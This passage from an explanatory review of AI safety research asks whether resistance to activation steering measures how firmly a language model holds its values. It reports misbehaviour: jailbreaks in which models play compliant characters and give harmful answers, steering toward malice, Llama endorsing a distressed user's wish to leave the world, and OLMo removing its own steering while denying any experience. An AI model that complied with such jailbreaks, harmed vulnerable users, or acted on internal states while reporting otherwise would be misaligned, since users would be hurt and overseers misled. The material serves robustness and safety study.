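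Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its responses and recovered in 3.8 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models restarted in at most 1.2 per cent and recovered in under 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. In one recovery, the 70B model was answering a question about probability while the researchers steered it toward body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an answer that scored 75 instead of 0. The new answer still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, from optics.

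The difference between models may not be due to size. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model 41 per cent of the way through its layers and the others 48 to 62 per cent through, and steering earlier leaves more layers to undo the effect. They acknowledge that they can't separate size from architecture and training. Self-correction doesn't depend on autoencoder features, since vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6 per cent.

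Reading off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, even if it doesn't detect the steering. The researchers had the unsteered model continue the off-topic openings of steered responses as if they were its own. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model on the same questions. Steering also made the corrections worse, since about 95 per cent of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering.

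It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards, while the steering continues. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text, using 447 recoveries:

| Steered text | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Response with no helpful opening | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic openings were as long as the model's own corrected text but produced only about half the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance, or the model's own corrective wording might be a better guide for what follows. Selection could also contribute, because a restart counts as a recovery only if it improves the score. The last row therefore probably leaves out failed restarts, while the middle row includes failed continuations.

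To find a mechanism, the researchers identified 26 features whose activity differed between responses paired with the right question and responses paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent and hardly changed the quality of first attempts. When random features with similar activity were removed instead, the rate was 4.2 per cent. The 26 features contribute to recoveries, but most recoveries happen without them. On 20 new questions, the rate fell from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, but this evidence is thin because the counts were only about 12 and 9 recoveries.

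Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect, raising restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent and recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without raising the share that succeeded.

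In a separate sweep of doses, the recovery rate peaked slightly below the calibrated threshold, by about 0.3 standard deviations of the thresholds across features, and fell at higher doses as the text became repetitive. The peak was only 1.0 per cent, because this sweep used the same boost for every feature, which was too strong for some and too weak for others. Recovery is therefore most common near the doses that determine a threshold, but it has little effect on an average score. If each recovery gained 50 points, a recovery rate of 3.8 per cent would change the average by about 2 points, and a rate of 14.8 per cent by about 7.

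The study steered models toward irrelevant topics, not character traits. An answer about closets that turns to cookery is obviously wrong, but a flattering answer can look normal. The study also excluded abstract features because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal, and character traits are closer to those features than to the topics tested. The recovery rate for sycophancy could therefore be well below 3.8 per cent, though the rate for malice might be higher because safety training teaches models to spot harmful text.

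### Refusals that return during reasoning

Some evidence suggests that gpt-oss-20b, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, can recover from malice. When Zeng and colleagues steered it with the transferred evil vector, it still refused some requests. They read the reasoning that led to these refusals and found that the model would start toward harmful content, remark on where its reasoning was going, and return to its safety policy. The vector was active throughout the reasoning, and the system prompt did not tell the model to be evil, so the refusals were not a reaction to such an instruction.

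Zeng and colleagues connect this to deliberative alignment, which trains models to consult written safety policies in their reasoning. Returning to policy is better evidence about a model's character than returning to the subject of closets, because the model is correcting toward a standard of conduct. But Zeng and colleagues did not report how often the model corrected itself or compare its behavior with and without reasoning. The harmful text alone may also have triggered the correction, as off-topic text did for Llama. A researcher could test this by giving the unsteered model the harmful opening of the reasoning and letting it continue.

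### Correction between layers

A model might also correct a push to its activations before it writes anything. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A basin is a region of activation space where the next layers draw nearby points together, so a small displacement shrinks.

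To find basins, they took an activation x and a direction u of length one at right angles to it, and moved around the circle

γ(θ) = |x|(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length one. Every point on the circle is as long as x, so length can't explain any difference between them. They passed each point through a block of layers f and measured the speed of the output,

|d f(γ(θ)) / dθ|

The layers compress differences between neighbouring points where the speed is low and stretch them where it is high. A basin appears as a dip in speed, and the boundary between two basins appears as a peak.

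Activations from ordinary text lay in separate basins with a clear barrier between them. Artificial activations with the same overall statistics usually shared a basin. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their length began to grow more like that of activations from ordinary text. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as gradual error correction.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had two basins along the refusal direction, one containing activations from helpful answers and the other activations from refusals. When the researchers asked why the sky is blue and pushed only the first token of the response into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the later tokens stayed in that basin without further steering. They may have stayed because an answer that opens as a refusal tends to continue as one, rather than because the basin held them there.

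They also tested whether basins could improve steering from English to Chinese. Instead of using one coefficient throughout, they set the strength separately for each token so that its activation landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. These are the results for 10,000 tokens from a source they had not used for tuning:

| Steering strength | Next token in another script | Next token Chinese |
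|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token | 3.9% | 82.4% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Tuning a single coefficient produced most of the improvement, and adaptive strength added only 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. But the adaptive method set almost all of its strengths using only the basins, so its success is evidence that the basins affect behaviour.

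If character traits have basins too, a single answer should respond to the dose in a step. It would hardly change while the activation stayed in its own basin, change abruptly at the boundary, and fail if the push overshot the next basin. A smooth S-shaped curve could then result from averaging over questions whose boundaries lie at different distances. If those distances follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the share of answers past the boundary at dose α is

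Φ((α − μ) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The half-maximal dose is then the average distance to the boundary. The steepness depends on s, so a gentle slope means that the questions differ, even if every answer changes abruptly. The simple theory of steering strength instead predicts that the log-odds change steadily from the smallest dose. A researcher could compare the two predictions by measuring the log-odds on one question at closely spaced doses.

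One experiment suggests that a new basin may not hold an activation firmly. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all fourteen cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the subtraction removed the steering effect unless it came late in the network. The layers in between had therefore not turned the added vector into a state that could sustain itself. This doesn't refute the basin account, because subtracting the vector might move the activation back across the same basin boundary.

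A wide basin could make a trait firm without any self-monitoring. In the language test, English had by far the largest basin, and it is also the main language of the training data. If kindness had a wide basin for a similar reason, its high threshold would be a real property of the trait. Finlayson and colleagues did not test kindness or any similar trait, and the closest one they tested was refusal.

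### Detecting the push

A model that could detect steering might react to the test itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direct check, in which researchers add a vector for some concept and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms. Moderate steering strengths worked best. When the researchers added the vector at later layers, a model sometimes reported it only after starting to write about the concept, so its own text may again have been the cue.

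In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they didn't change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified this as an injected thought. The models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation when they could also choose "textual manipulation". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports of injected thoughts may only reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual, though they don't claim models lack introspection.

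The models' reports are also vague about what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tested 821 concepts on Qwen and Llama models, argues that models can detect an injection without identifying the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also cites evidence for this, and warns that an injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Detecting an injection without identifying it would be of little use for correcting a particular trait.

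But a model that denies being steered may still carry an internal signal of it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found clear signs of detection in the residual stream of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though the model denied any injection. The signs weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

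Detection doesn't seem to bring resistance. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report steering. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, went from detecting 7.9 per cent of new concepts to 95.5 per cent, with no false alarms. Detection rose sharply with dose, from 0 per cent at a coefficient of 0.5 to 94 per cent at 2 in Gemma 2 9B. They had expected a sharp rise because, in a simple statistical model, the strength of the signal is

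α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance of ordinary activations. A push of a given length is therefore easiest to detect along directions in which activations normally vary little.

Rivera and Africa steered five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the wrong answer more often after the training than before it, and Gemma's rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. Part of the increase arose because the untrained models became incoherent under steering. At the highest dose, 55 per cent of untrained Qwen2.5-32B's responses were incoherent and so did not count as the wrong answer, while the trained version stayed fluent and was wrong. Fine-tuning also made Qwen less safe without any steering, raising its compliance with harmful requests from 1 to 23 per cent. The study therefore can't show that detection itself weakens a model, but it found no evidence that detection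 helps.

A model can also respond to steering without reporting it. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes steering OLMo-2-32B along a direction for valence (roughly, good or bad feeling) and giving it a tool that removed the steering. At full negative strength, the model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with about 7 per cent for random directions and 4 to 5 per cent for positive steering. In one conversation it used the tool in the same turn as it denied having personal experiences, so a judge who read only the text would have missed the response.

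### Whether steering will stop working

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the usable range of steering strengths will shrink as models improve. A model recovers from steering that is too weak and loses its abilities under steering that is too strong. If these two limits met, no steering strength would work. The post cites the recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B and the evidence that models can detect steering. It also points out how quickly models became able to recognise safety tests, which matters because researchers use steering to suppress that recognition.

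The writer tested the argument on Gemma 3 models by asking what kind of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering them toward "owl". Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still solve simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent first. Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

Several commenters objected that the method was too crude. The vector came from a single contrast between "owl" and "hawk", and they suggested steering more layers and using more varied questions. One commenter, who was developing the method in *AntiPaSTO*, reported no clear decline with size in Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters. Another objected that steering methods could improve along with models. The writer replied that a lasting solution would be better than having to keep finding better methods.

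The test also doesn't show that larger models notice steering. The writer suspects that larger models mostly just store facts more redundantly, across more layers, which would make them passively insensitive to steering. Other evidence on size is mixed. In the study of tool choice, larger models were easier to steer than most small ones, but McKenzie and colleagues cite work on Llama 2 in which steering became less effective as models got larger. The argument justifies repeating measurements on each new model, but not yet expecting steering to fail.

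### Measuring recovery separately

Because recovery happens partway through an answer, a researcher should measure one threshold from first attempts and another from whole responses. Suppose that a trait's log-odds in first attempts start at −4 and rise by 2 for each unit of dose, so that half of first attempts show the trait at a dose of 2. If the model corrects 30 per cent of those attempts at every dose, the trait reaches 50 per cent of final answers only at a dose of about 2.5. If it corrects half of them, the trait never reaches 50 per cent of final answers, even though steering affects first attempts exactly as before. Multiple-choice tests can't detect recovery, because the answer ends before the model can correct itself. Recovery may be one reason why Raj found that steering controlled written answers less reliably than multiple-choice ones, though Raj did not test for it.

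If a model can reason before answering, researchers should test it with and without reasoning at the same steering strengths. If malice appears at a relative strength of 0.15 without reasoning and 0.30 with it, turning reasoning off to save time halves the model's apparent robustness. The judge should score the reasoning and the answer separately, so that the scores distinguish a harmful plan followed by a refusal from no harmful plan.

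At each steering strength, studies should also report the share of responses that restart and the share of restarts that succeed. Silent recoveries, in which the model returns to the topic without saying so, are harder to count. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that looked for any return to the topic, but a human gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to the responses the judge rated 8 or more. Scoring the beginning and end of each response separately, without telling the judge to look for a recovery, might work better.

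If a model became better at monitoring itself, every threshold could rise even if its values stayed the same. An instruction to stay on track nearly quadrupled Llama's recovery rate, and a later model might monitor itself that way by default. Researchers can help detect this by calibrating on neutral targets, such as cookery, if they compare the old and new versions' recovery rates as well as their threshold doses.

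## Whether steering resistance predicts resistance to other pressures

If a threshold dose measures how robust a trait is, it should predict whether the trait persists without steering under hostile prompts, in long conversations and after further training. To be useful, it should also predict this better than the model's ordinary behaviour, which is much easier to measure. No study appears to have measured threshold doses for a character trait in a set of models and correlated them with any of these outcomes. The nearest evidence comes from studies that connect steering vectors, but not threshold doses, to other pressures.

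### Fine-tuning along persona vectors

Chen and colleagues built datasets that give a model bad traits and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on them. One dataset contained math problems with wrong answers, and training on it made a model malicious, sycophantic and prone to inventing facts. How far training moved the model's activations along each persona vector correlated strongly with the changes in the traits.

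Anthropic's researchers could also predict how a trait would change before training the model. For each dataset, they calculated how much further its answers lay along a persona vector than the answers the model would have written itself. The larger the difference, the more the model showed the trait after training. Anthropic reports that the calculation also worked on a large collection of real conversations, where it identified samples that strengthened a trait even after a language model had filtered out those that openly showed it.

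Steering toward a bad trait during training limited how much of the trait the model acquired, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine. Suppose fitting the data requires a shift of 5 units along the evil vector. If steering supplies 4 units, the weights only have to change enough to supply 1. When the researcher stops steering, the model keeps a shift of 1 unit instead of 5.

These experiments suggest that fine-tuning and steering act partly along the same direction. They don't show that a model that is hard to steer is also hard to fine-tune, because the forecasts compared different datasets on the same model. Testing the robustness proposal would require forecasts for different models trained on the same dataset.

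Steering and training also overlap only partly. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares their effects on a model's tendency to rely on the text it is given. Steering raised the score from 0.467 to 0.584 and preference optimization raised it to 0.759, so steering reproduced 40 per cent of the gain from training. A larger steering dose did slightly worse. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes building a steering vector into a model's weights and then fine-tuning the model. Its subtitle is "behavioural recovery without weight-edit reversal", meaning that the old behaviour returned while the edit stayed in the weights. If fine-tuning can change a trait by a route other than the steering direction, a threshold dose along that direction may poorly predict how well the trait survives training.

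### Drift away from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are larger than most models in this literature. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and subtracted its average activation in these roles from its average activation as the ordinary helpful Assistant. The resulting vector, the Assistant Axis, points toward the default persona.

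Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to adopt another identity. When told that it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. Under steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, an experienced software developer, and under stronger steering it talked about praying to the god of the code.

Ordinary conversation moved the models in the same direction. Another language model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, even though the simulated user wasn't trying to break their character. In a separate case study, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

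The drift depended on more than the length of the conversation. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply lay on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The messages in a long conversation may therefore act more like a series of separate doses than like one slowly rising dose.

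Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis is related to harm by starting conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then following each with harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with those requests, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance explains only part of the harm, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

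They also tested whether keeping the model near the Assistant would prevent harm. Their method, activation capping, replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and τ is a minimum set in advance. If the component of h along v is below τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it leaves h alone. The researchers tested it against jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would comply. Across the three models, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the bare requests. Capping several layers at once in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four ability tests.

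This is causal evidence that hostile prompts act partly by shifting a model's activations along a direction that can also be used for steering. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. But they did not compare how much steering each model withstood with how far it drifted, and three models would be too few for a useful correlation.

### Examples in the prompt as a second dose

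Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer the closest theoretical link between dose and resistance to prompts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a psychopath, a narcissist or another unwelcome persona would. They then asked a new question while steering the model toward or away from the same persona. Their theory is that examples and steering add up in log-odds:

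log-odds of the persona's answer = b + kα + γN^q

As before, b is the starting log-odds and k is the sensitivity to steering. N is the number of examples, γ is the weight they carry, and q is below 1 because each further example adds less. The researchers fitted the equation to data from some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. The equation also predicted how many examples would raise the probability of the persona's answer to 50%, with a correlation of 0.97.

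Setting the log-odds to zero gives both thresholds. Without examples, the threshold dose is −b/k. Without steering, the number of examples needed is (−b/γ)^(1/q). The margin −b appears in both, so a threshold dose would predict resistance to examples if models differed only in their margins. The prediction could fail if they also differed in k or γ. In these invented cases, γ is 1 and q is 0.5.

| Model | b | k | Threshold dose | Examples needed |
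|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 2 | 2.0 | 16 |
| B | −6 | 2 | 3.0 | 36 |
| C | −6 | 4 | 1.5 | 36 |

B is firmer than A by both measures. C withstands more than twice as many examples as A but yields to a smaller dose.

The high correlations come from varying the dose within a model, so they don't show which case is typical across different models. The additive rule also held only at moderate doses, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini would therefore have scored as very robust to steering, regardless of how examples might have affected it.

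### When different kinds of robustness disagree

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether steering resistance predicts resistance to other pressures. Across 65 versions of one model trained to suppress certain knowledge, those more vulnerable to attacks on their activations also tended to be more vulnerable to attacks through prompts. However, suppressed knowledge is not a character trait, and the researchers optimised their perturbations as attacks instead of measuring the minimum strength needed to change the model's behaviour. They found no clear correlation in nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, though nine is too few to rule one out.

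*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a case where ranking models by steering resistance seems to conflict with ranking them by jailbreak resistance. Without steering, larger Qwen models resisted jailbreaks better than smaller ones, but steering changed their vulnerability more. Some of this larger change may be an artefact, because the same steering multiplier isn't equivalent across models, and a model that starts with few failures has more room to get worse.

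A model can hold up under one pressure and give way under another, so one threshold dose can't predict every result. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned their values from the start of pretraining. After further training on chemistry texts, these models still scored higher than others on tests of values. But every model became easier to jailbreak, with success rates rising from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and the early training gave no clear protection. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that compassion for animals in an 8-billion-parameter model faded under training for helpfulness but survived training on code. The threshold dose can also change when a chat model starts working as an agent.

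Maiya and colleagues tested depth of character more directly. They trained three models of up to 8 billion parameters to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. They first trained each model to prefer a teacher model's in-character answers to its own, then trained it on its own reflections and conversations with itself. To test the personas, they told the models in eight ways to stop role-playing and used a classifier to identify the persona from the answers. On average, trained personas survived best and those set by a system prompt survived worst. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

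In a second test, they gave each model an ordinary assistant's answer as the start of the conversation and asked it to continue. They scored how well the classifier could still recognise the persona, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With reflections and self-conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

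This study uses steering to produce personas, so its results don't show whether a trained persona resists steering. The classifier may also respond mainly to manner, and a sarcastic tone could persist under pressure that would change a value. But Maiya and colleagues released all their trained models, so another team could measure the models' threshold doses and compare them with these scores.

### Steering as a drug

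The main philosophical objection to the measure is that steering bypasses the reasons behind a value. A kind person helps because someone is in distress, and a threat, a bribe or an argument tests that kindness by giving the person a competing reason. Steering gives the model no such reason. If a drug made a kind person cruel for an evening, few people would conclude that the kindness had been shallow. If the drug had no effect on someone else, that might be because they metabolized it quickly rather than because they had better values.

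The reply is that a value has a small safety margin if a slight internal shift overturns it, whatever reasons support it. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) takes this view and reports that minor shifts in hidden activations can make aligned models give unsafe answers. It attributes this to training that teaches surface-level refusals without changing the model's internal representations enough. The earlier *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) used "shallow" for a different weakness, that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Che and colleagues appeal to the engineering practice of testing structures under greater loads than they will meet in use.

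Many hostile prompts resemble steering in that they give the model no reasons, so the drug objection is not decisive. A hundred examples of psychopathic answers contain no argument for psychopathy, but they still change what the model does, and their effect adds to that of steering. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreak text moves the activations for harmful requests toward those for harmless requests. The objection is stronger against predictions about pressures that do work through reasons, such as a false but plausible story about why an exception is justified. A model might see through the story by thinking carefully, and a steering test may never measure that ability. Threshold doses should therefore predict resistance to repeated examples better than they predict resistance to arguments, and researchers could check this.

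The objection also holds when steering distorts the model's reading of the situation. If steering makes a dangerous request look harmless, the model may comply with its values intact. A researcher can test for this by asking the model, steered at the same strength, whether the request is harmful. If it recognises the harm and complies anyway, that is better evidence that steering overcame the value.

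The safety-margin reply depends on what counts as a slight push. A push of 20 per cent of the residual length sounds small, but the trait may be safe in practice if no prompt or conversation moves the model nearly that far. The measurements by Lu and colleagues suggest a way to set the scale. A researcher could record how far the most disruptive conversations move the activation along the steering direction, then divide the threshold push by that distance. If malice appears at a push of length 12, the margin is only 1.2 if the worst conversations move the activation by 10, but 6 if they move it by 2. The ratio is rough because strange text produces strange activations, so part of the movement may result from the behaviour rather than cause it.

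A high threshold is also not always desirable. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model that recovers from steering can't distinguish hostile steering from helpful steering. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) shows the same problem with prompts, in a test that required models to accept valid corrections when their medical answers were wrong and resist mere pressure when they were right. With the method that made models most correctable, they accepted 98 per cent of the corrections but met both requirements only 36 per cent of the time. With the best method overall, they met both requirements 90 per cent of the time but accepted only 60 per cent of the corrections.

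### An experiment that could decide the question

A good test would start from one model, because versions of the same model avoid many of the problems of comparing doses. The value could be candour, with flattery as the opposing trait. The researcher would train five kinds of version:

| Version | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Firm | To be candid, whoever asks for flattery |
| Command | To be candid unless an authorised operator orders flattery |
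| Loose | To be candid unless anyone at all asks for flattery |
| Neutral | Unrelated text, for the same number of steps |
| Shuffled | The firm version's examples, with good and bad answers swapped at random |

The shuffled version tests whether exposure to the training prompts alone makes a model firmer. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), training Gemma-2-27B with a moral reward cut the damage from hostile personas by a factor of 5.8. Training with a random reward exposed the model to the same personas but produced no comparable robustness.

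Eight versions of each kind, with different random seeds and amounts of training, would give 40 models. If the observed correlation between dose and outcome were 0.5, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.70, compared with −0.25 to 0.87 for nine models. This assumes the versions are independent, which is not quite true. The researcher should also check the correlation within each kind, because the overall correlation might only reflect differences between the kinds of training.

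For each version, the researcher would find the smallest relative strengths that produce flattery in 10 per cent and in 50 per cent of coherent answers. The steering directions would include several vectors from the starting model and several from the version itself, along with random controls and neutral targets. Vectors from the starting model may well still work on the later versions. Herbster and colleagues applied an honesty vector from an aligned model to a version that narrow fine-tuning had made dishonest. Their two selective methods raised its honesty score from 46 per cent to 79 and 75 per cent.

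The command version should also be steered along the difference between its activations with and without an authorised order. Training may have built an internal switch that a small push in this direction can flip, even if candour withstands the ordinary flattery vectors. All the steering tests should run without an authorised order in the prompt.

After fixing the doses, the researcher would publish a predicted ranking for each outcome, and a separate team would then measure:

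- how many examples of flattery in the prompt make half of the answers flattering
- how often the model flatters under persona prompts, false arguments and forged orders
- how soon it starts to flatter in long conversations with emotional users
- how many training steps on flattering answers it takes to make half of its answers flattering
- how much candour survives ordinary training for helpfulness and for coding

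*TRACER* (2026), a study of attacks that hide instructions in documents and tool results, distinguishes a model's average resistance from how much its resistance varies across types of attack. The team should also report both here.

The dose also has to improve on simpler forecasts. The researcher could use half of the versions to fit

resistance = c₀ + c₁·(unsteered log-odds of flattery) + c₂·log(threshold dose)

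and use the other half to test whether the last term makes the predictions more accurate. If it doesn't, the unsteered log-odds are enough and the steering sweeps are unnecessary. Another rival is the coherence of a model's internal value representations, which *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) correlates with how well trained behaviour survives a misleading start to the answer.

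### Whether obeying commands makes values shallow

The same experiment would test the worry that a model trained to set its values aside on command holds them only shallowly. This could mean that command training leaves candour weaker than firm training would, or weaker than it was before. Suppose the threshold doses were 0.22 for the firm versions, 0.17 for the command versions, 0.15 for the neutral ones and 0.08 for the loose ones. Command training would then have strengthened candour, though less than firm training did. The command versions would need a lower threshold dose than the neutral ones to show that learning to obey had weakened candour.

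| Command versions' dose, compared with neutral | Command versions under user pressure and fine-tuning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Fail sooner | Supports the claim and the measure |
| Equal | Hold as long | Counts against the claim |
| Lower | Hold as long | Counts against the claim, and the dose gave a false alarm |
| Equal | Fail sooner | Supports the claim, but the dose missed the weakness |

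In the last two rows, the outcomes count for more than the dose because they involve pressures that a deployed model will face. "Equal" should mean within a margin fixed in advance, such as 10 per cent, since noisy data can hide a real difference. The loose versions check whether the method can detect shallow values. If they need as large a dose as the firm ones, it can't, and a tie between the command and neutral versions would mean little.

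The command versions might also fail only under forged orders, or only when a researcher steers them along the command direction. That would refute the general claim, since their candour would resist all other pressures as well as before. The weakness would be in how the model recognises an authorised order, and developers could try to fix that without giving up the ability to overrule the model.

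Existing results don't settle the dispute. The medical study suggests that models that yield more readily to good corrections also yield more readily to bad pressure. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) suggests otherwise. A prompt for a harmful medical persona lowered the score of a model trained for beneficial traits by 0.12, compared with about 0.25 for the baseline model, while a helpful persona raised both scores by about 0.09. Training made the model harder to push toward harm but no less responsive to good instructions. However, the helpful persona didn't require the model to give up a value, which is the case that matters for obedience.
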